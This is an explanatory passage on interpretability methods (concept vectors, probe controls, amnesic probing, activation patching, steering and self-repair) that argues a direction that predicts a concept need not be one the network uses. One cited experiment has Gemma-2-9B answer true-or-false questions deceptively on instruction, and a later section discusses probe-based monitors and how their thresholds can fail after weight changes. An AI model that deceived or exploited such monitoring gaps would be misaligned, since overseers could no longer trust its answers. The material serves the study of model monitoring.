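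The better-scoring CAVs failed the similarity check. The CAV for regular blood vessels was more similar to the one for irregular blood vessels than to any other. Both used the same counterexamples, pictures without visible vessels, so both may have represented the presence of vessels rather than their regularity. To capture what makes vessels irregular, a CAV would need regular vessels among its counterexamples. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could support meaningful TCAV scores, even though many of the scores agreed across layers and linked irregular features to malignancy, as doctors would expect.

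### Directions that depend on position

If every dent in the example pictures is on the left side of the can, the CAV may represent "dent on the left". In a layer that keeps a grid of positions, a CAV has a separate vector of weights for each position, and the length of each vector shows how much that position counts. If the weights are (3, 4) on the left and (0, 0) on the right, the lengths are 5 and 0, so the right side has no effect on the reading. Nicolson and colleagues found this pattern when they trained CAVs on pictures with stripes or colours on only one side.

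Some concepts include a position in the image. In the melanoma network, the CAV for dark corners correctly gave most weight to the corners in early layers. The CAV for dark borders gave most weight to the top, although such borders can appear on any side. Randomly flipping the example pictures made this CAV more accurate but hardly changed where its weights were concentrated. The uneven weighting may therefore come partly from the network itself, in which case more varied examples would not fully remove it.

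## Whether the network uses what an indicator reads

Even an accurate indicator may read information that has no effect on the network's output. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first, *a*₁, outputs 1 for dented cans and 0 for the rest. The second, *a*₂, outputs 1 under a dim lamp and 0 under a bright one. The network raises an alarm when 2*a*₁ − 1 is above 0. Of 100 cans, 50 are dented, and the dim lamp happened to light 45 of these and 5 of the others. A probe that predicts dents from *a*₂ alone is therefore right for 90 cans. But setting *a*₂ to zero for every can changes none of the alarms, while setting *a*₁ to zero removes them all.

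Real networks may contain information that they don't use. In a network that detects disease in chest X-rays, the activations clearly separate patients by sex and, less strongly, by race. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) found no obvious separation by sex or race in the network's outputs, which suggests that the network doesn't use either to detect disease. But a small effect might not be visible in a plot of the outputs, so a firmer answer requires an experiment.

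### Arbitrary labels as a control

Before asking whether the network uses a property, researchers check that the probe's accuracy reflects the activations rather than the probe's ability to memorise. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of the language model ELMo. For comparison, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising each word's tag.

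A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags. A larger probe, with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, and it was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. The larger probe's accuracy on parts of speech is therefore weak evidence about how ELMo represents grammar. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten neurons hardly changed that accuracy but lowered its score on the random tags to 80.6%.

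A control should also test for the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run would succeed. Copying early states succeeds more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

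*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that a high score on random labels may depend on what the activations contain as well as on the probe. Selectivity also can't show whether the network uses a property. The probe on *a*₂ would pass the selectivity test easily, since a single yes-or-no number is little help in memorising arbitrary labels.

### Erasing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed a property from a network's activations and measured how the network's behaviour changed, to test whether it used the property. They studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from the surrounding text. They trained a linear probe for the property, removed the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common label.

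To remove a direction *v* of length 1 from an activation vector *a*, the method calculates

new *a* = *a* − (*v*·*a*) *v*.

If *a* is (5, 5) and *v* is (0.6, 0.8), then *v*·*a* is 7. Subtracting 7*v* from *a* gives the new vector (5 − 4.2, 5 − 5.6) = (0.8, −0.6), whose reading along *v* is zero.

Removing many directions could harm the model whatever they represent, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. BERT's word accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

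| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad parts of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Types of name | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Starts of phrases | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
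| Ends of phrases | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Parts of speech clearly matter to the predictions, because erasing information about them did far more damage than removing random directions. Phrase boundaries were easy to read from the activations, but erasing information about them did no harm. The fall to 7.1% after erasing grammatical relations is much weaker evidence than it appears, because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations at random was almost as damaging.

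These results came from text in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. With the word hidden, as in most of BERT's training, accuracy was 57.7% before any erasure, and erasing the starts and ends of phrases lowered it by 0.8 and 1.5 points. Random removal lowered it by 0.3 and 0.4 points, so BERT may make some small use of phrase boundaries after all. The researchers also erased the properties just before the final prediction step, so earlier layers could already have used them.

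Erasing one property can also remove information about related ones. For example, if most dented cans are also scratched, removing the directions that predict dents will remove much of the information about scratches. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the true labels of the erased property and retrained the final step. Word accuracy recovered to more than 92% for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 73.8%. For that property, the erasure had evidently removed other useful information.

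*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores an intervention by the harmonic mean of its completeness, or how fully it removes the property, and its selectivity, which here means how well it preserves other properties. An erasure with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.5 scores 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64. An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective but scores zero because its completeness is zero. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeats the BERT experiments with methods intended to remove less unrelated information.

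### Removing or amplifying a direction

A narrower test changes a single direction or a few features, as De Santis and colleagues did when they removed the glare feature from their detector. The result comes from making a sizeable change and observing the output, unlike the TCAV scores for bearing faults.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked a small Gemma model 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. From the fifth layer on, a probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly. One sparse autoencoder feature was active for 88% of the invented things and none of the real ones. But the model still made up answers to most of the questions about invented things, and amplifying that feature by a factor of up to 50 didn't make it refuse more often. Adding the difference between the average activations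 for invented and real things to the model's activations made it refuse less often.

The same model usually wrapped data in formatting marks, and in this case a single direction both detected and controlled the marks. Adding a small amount of that direction removed the marks from all the test answers. A direction that detects a behaviour well therefore may or may not control it.

A direction that reliably detects a concept can suppress that concept when added to the activations. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found such directions in three language models, across five concepts. They could identify many of these directions by checking whether later parts of the network responded as if the concept were absent. Reversing those directions improved an established method of controlling the models in 27 of 30 experiments.

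Removing a direction may sometimes fail to change behaviour because the probe is weak. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested three directions, from different models, meant to represent a model's tendency to give in and change its answer. The direction with a probe score of 0.632 was statistically significant, but removing it had no effect on behaviour, and neither did removing the one that scored 0.710. Removing the one that scored 0.778 cut the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Three directions from different models can't establish a general threshold, but they show that removing a direction with a statistically significant probe score doesn't always change behaviour.

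*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examines which sparse autoencoder features account for a probe's effect. The researchers told Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, then removed features linked to a probe for truth. The table shows how many answers changed under each method of choosing 16 features to remove.

| Features removed | Answers changed |
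|---|---|
| Closest in direction to the probe | 6.1% |
| Largest estimated effect on the answer | 5.4% |
| High on both of these rankings | 12.1% |
| Largest contribution to the probe's reading | 17.6% |
| Random | 0.8% |

Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1%. Removing the features closest to it had much less effect, partly because a feature can align with the probe but rarely be active. The ranking that worked best also accounted for how active each feature was. A probe can therefore help to find features the network uses, but a list of the features best aligned with it explains the network's answers poorly.

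The edits did not make the model honest. In one test, removing 16 features changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "true" to "false", and lowered accuracy from 40% to 33%. An engineer repairing a network therefore has to check that an edit changes the output in the right direction, not just that it changes the output.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that features chosen by their effect on a model's output worked much better for changing its text than features chosen by what activates them. An engineer therefore can't reliably predict what strengthening a feature will do from a name based on what activates it.

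### Swapping activations between inputs

The most direct test, activation patching, copies activations from the network's run on one input into its run on another. If the alarm sounds for an undented can when the researcher copies in a dented can's activations at some layer, those activations carry information that the later layers can use. The copied values come from a real input, so the researcher doesn't have to invent them.

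Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, swapped activations between pictures in a vision transformer trained to count black shapes. The network divides a picture into patches and computes an activation vector for each. In the last layers, probes could read the total count from a shape's patch with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those activations didn't change the network's answer. In the middle layers, probes read the count poorly, but copying a shape's activations from a two-shape picture into a one-shape picture could change the answer from one to two. The one-shape picture already contained the same shape, so the copied activations must have carried some information about the rest of the two-shape picture.

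Researchers can also swap the reading along a single direction and leave the rest of the vector alone:

new *a* = *a* + (*v*·*s* − *v*·*a*) *v*,

where *s* comes from the other input. With *v* = (0.6, 0.8), *a* = (1, 2) and *s* = (6, 2), the readings are 2.2 and 5.2. The swap adds 3*v*, which gives (2.8, 4.4), and the new reading is 5.2.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, swapped readings between people along directions for year of birth in Llama-2-7B. If the model uses a direction, giving somebody born in the 1920s the reading of somebody born in the 1980s should move the predicted decade accordingly. With a direction from an ordinary regression probe, the prediction hardly moved, and the error relative to the intended decade was 13.7, the same as without a swap. A probe with a penalty on large weights fitted the data less closely but reduced the error to 7.1. A direction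 trained to make the swaps work reduced it to 6.4. This direction lay 26 degrees from the penalised probe's direction and 85 degrees from the ordinary probe's.

The reason lies in how regression sets its weights. Along each main axis of variation in the activations,

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + penalty).

Suppose the activations have a variance of 0.0001 along one axis and a chance covariance of 0.001 with the label. Along a second axis, they have a variance of 4 and a genuine covariance of 1 with the label. Without a penalty, the probe's weights are 10 on the first axis and 0.25 on the second. A penalty of 0.1 changes the weights to about 0.01 and 0.24, so the probe points mostly along the second axis.

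Testing a probe on new data won't always reveal this problem. Emneby and colleagues also studied a small transformer, in which the ordinary probe predicted new data better than the penalised one, but swaps along the ordinary probe's direction had almost no effect. They chose the penalty by trying swaps, so an engineer who sets it by accuracy alone may not get the same benefit. They also tested only probes that predict numbers, while most probes are classifiers.

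The model used information about birth years, but not along the ordinary probe's direction. So even if removing or swapping a "dent" direction has no effect, the network may still detect dents in another way.

A very large effect can be misleading too. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, studied methods that learn which part of an activation vector to swap. In one model, swapping a learned direction moved the model's verdict on a film review three times as far as swapping the whole vector at the same place. They proved that the effects of perpendicular parts add up approximately to the effect of the whole. If the whole has an effect of 2 and the learned part has an effect of 6, the rest must have an effect of about −4. The learned part is then one of two parts with opposing effects, rather than a purer version of the concept. Training the method to match the whole vector's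 effect, instead of rewarding larger effects, removed most of the excess.

### Activations that never normally occur

Editing activations can produce a combination of values that no real input would. Suppose the activations for dented cans fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge, but replacing the second number of (1, 0) with that of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common kinds of intervention all moved activations away from their natural range. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate a part of the network that real inputs never reach.

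*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates the danger with a network of three hidden neurons. In one such network, the first and third neurons copy the input, the second is always zero, and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third. Inputs of 1 and 3 give activations of (1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 3) and outputs of 1 and 3. Suppose we run the network on 1 but replace the reading along the diagonal between the first two neurons with the reading from the input of 3. The activations become (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, exactly as if the input were 3, although the first neuron is not connected to the output and the second is never active in normal use.

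One check is to remove the disconnected part of the direction and repeat the swap. In this example, only the second neuron remains, and it is zero for both inputs, so the effect disappears. The check is harder to apply in a large network, and *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that nobody knows in advance which successful interventions on a real network work for the right reason.

Setting a neuron to zero can be a large edit. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure edits on a scale where +1 leaves the neuron at its normal value and −1 gives it the value from a matching input of the opposite class. If a neuron outputs 6 for a true statement and 4 for its false counterpart, the midpoint is 5 and each unit on the scale is a change of 1 in the output. Setting the neuron to zero then puts it at −5, far beyond the −1 that changing the statement from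 true to false would produce.

### Compensation by other parts of the network

Removing a component may have little effect because other components compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that removing one attention layer from a language model caused another to compensate. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found such compensation in models of several families and sizes, though it was usually partial and varied greatly from one prompt to another.

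Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this apparent compensation is not a reaction to damage. Suppose one neuron adds 10 to the score for "true", and a later neuron always subtracts 0.3 for every unit of that signal, so the total is 7. Removing the first neuron also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by 7 instead of 10. The later neuron appears to compensate only because it no longer has a signal to oppose. In four language models judging whether statements were true, 68 of the 81 later components tested responded roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. The researchers chose components whose weights were linked to words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion may differ elsewhere.

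Such opposing components might also explain some of the reversed directions that Torop and colleagues found, since a component that responds to a concept by counteracting it would still be a good detector of that concept.

In other cases the network has real backup components. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds them by removing the main components first and then testing which of the remaining ones have become important. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that removing one sparse autoencoder feature rarely changed the behaviour it was known to be tied to, partly because the model used the same information at several tokens. An engineer who removes one "glare" feature and sees no change should therefore remove related features together before concluding that glare is irrelevant.

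### When prediction is enough

One reply is that a monitor only has to predict accurately. The probe on *a*₂ is right for 90 of 100 cans whether or not the network uses *a*₂. Similarly, a hot bearing housing is a useful warning of wear even if the heat did not cause it. The rates of misses and false alarms are what matter for an alarm about the input, such as one that flags high-stakes conversations.

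The reply doesn't extend to explanations. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) shows that good predictors need not be causes and that a prediction can leave out causes. Suppose a blocked filter lowers the oil pressure, and the low pressure shuts down a machine. If a model already has the pressure as an input, adding the state of the filter may not improve its prediction, but a mechanic needs to know about the filter. Choi and colleagues' detection completeness has a similar limit, since concepts can reproduce a detector's decisions even if the detector doesn't rely on them.

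The difference matters when repairing the network. An engineer who finds that *a*₂ predicts the alarms might suppress it to prevent false ones, but the alarms would not change.

Prediction can also fail when conditions change. If the factory replaces its bright lamp with a second dim one, *a*₂ becomes 1 for every can. The probe then labels every can as dented, while the network, which uses only *a*₁, remains accurate. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found something similar in small networks that complete bracket sequences. Probes could read how deeply the brackets were nested, but removing the directions the probes used had almost no effect on the networks' accuracy. Blocking attention to the matching opening bracket cut accuracy by about 97 percentage points. On longer or more deeply nested sequences, the depth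 readings got worse, while attention to the matching bracket stayed almost perfect.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers read the attention directly but had to train a probe for the depth. A second experiment used probes for both kinds of property, in a network that had to match a verb to its subject. The task requires knowing whether the subject is singular or plural, and the probe for this remained at least 99% accurate on changed sentences. The probe for how many other nouns came between subject and verb, which the task doesn't require, did far worse than always guessing the average. Part of that gap may arise because a count, unlike a choice between two options, can be wrong by any amount.

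Even if the network uses what an indicator reads, the indicator can fail after the network is changed. Armenta (2026) emphasises in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* that different weights can produce the same outputs with different hidden activations. In many networks, for example, an engineer can double a neuron's incoming weights and constant term and halve its outgoing weights. The output stays the same for every input, but the neuron's activation doubles. If an alarm sounds when that activation exceeds 5, an input that used to produce an activation of 3 now produces 6 and sets off the alarm. Checking that an updated network still gives the same answers is therefore not enough to show that its old probes and thresholds still work.
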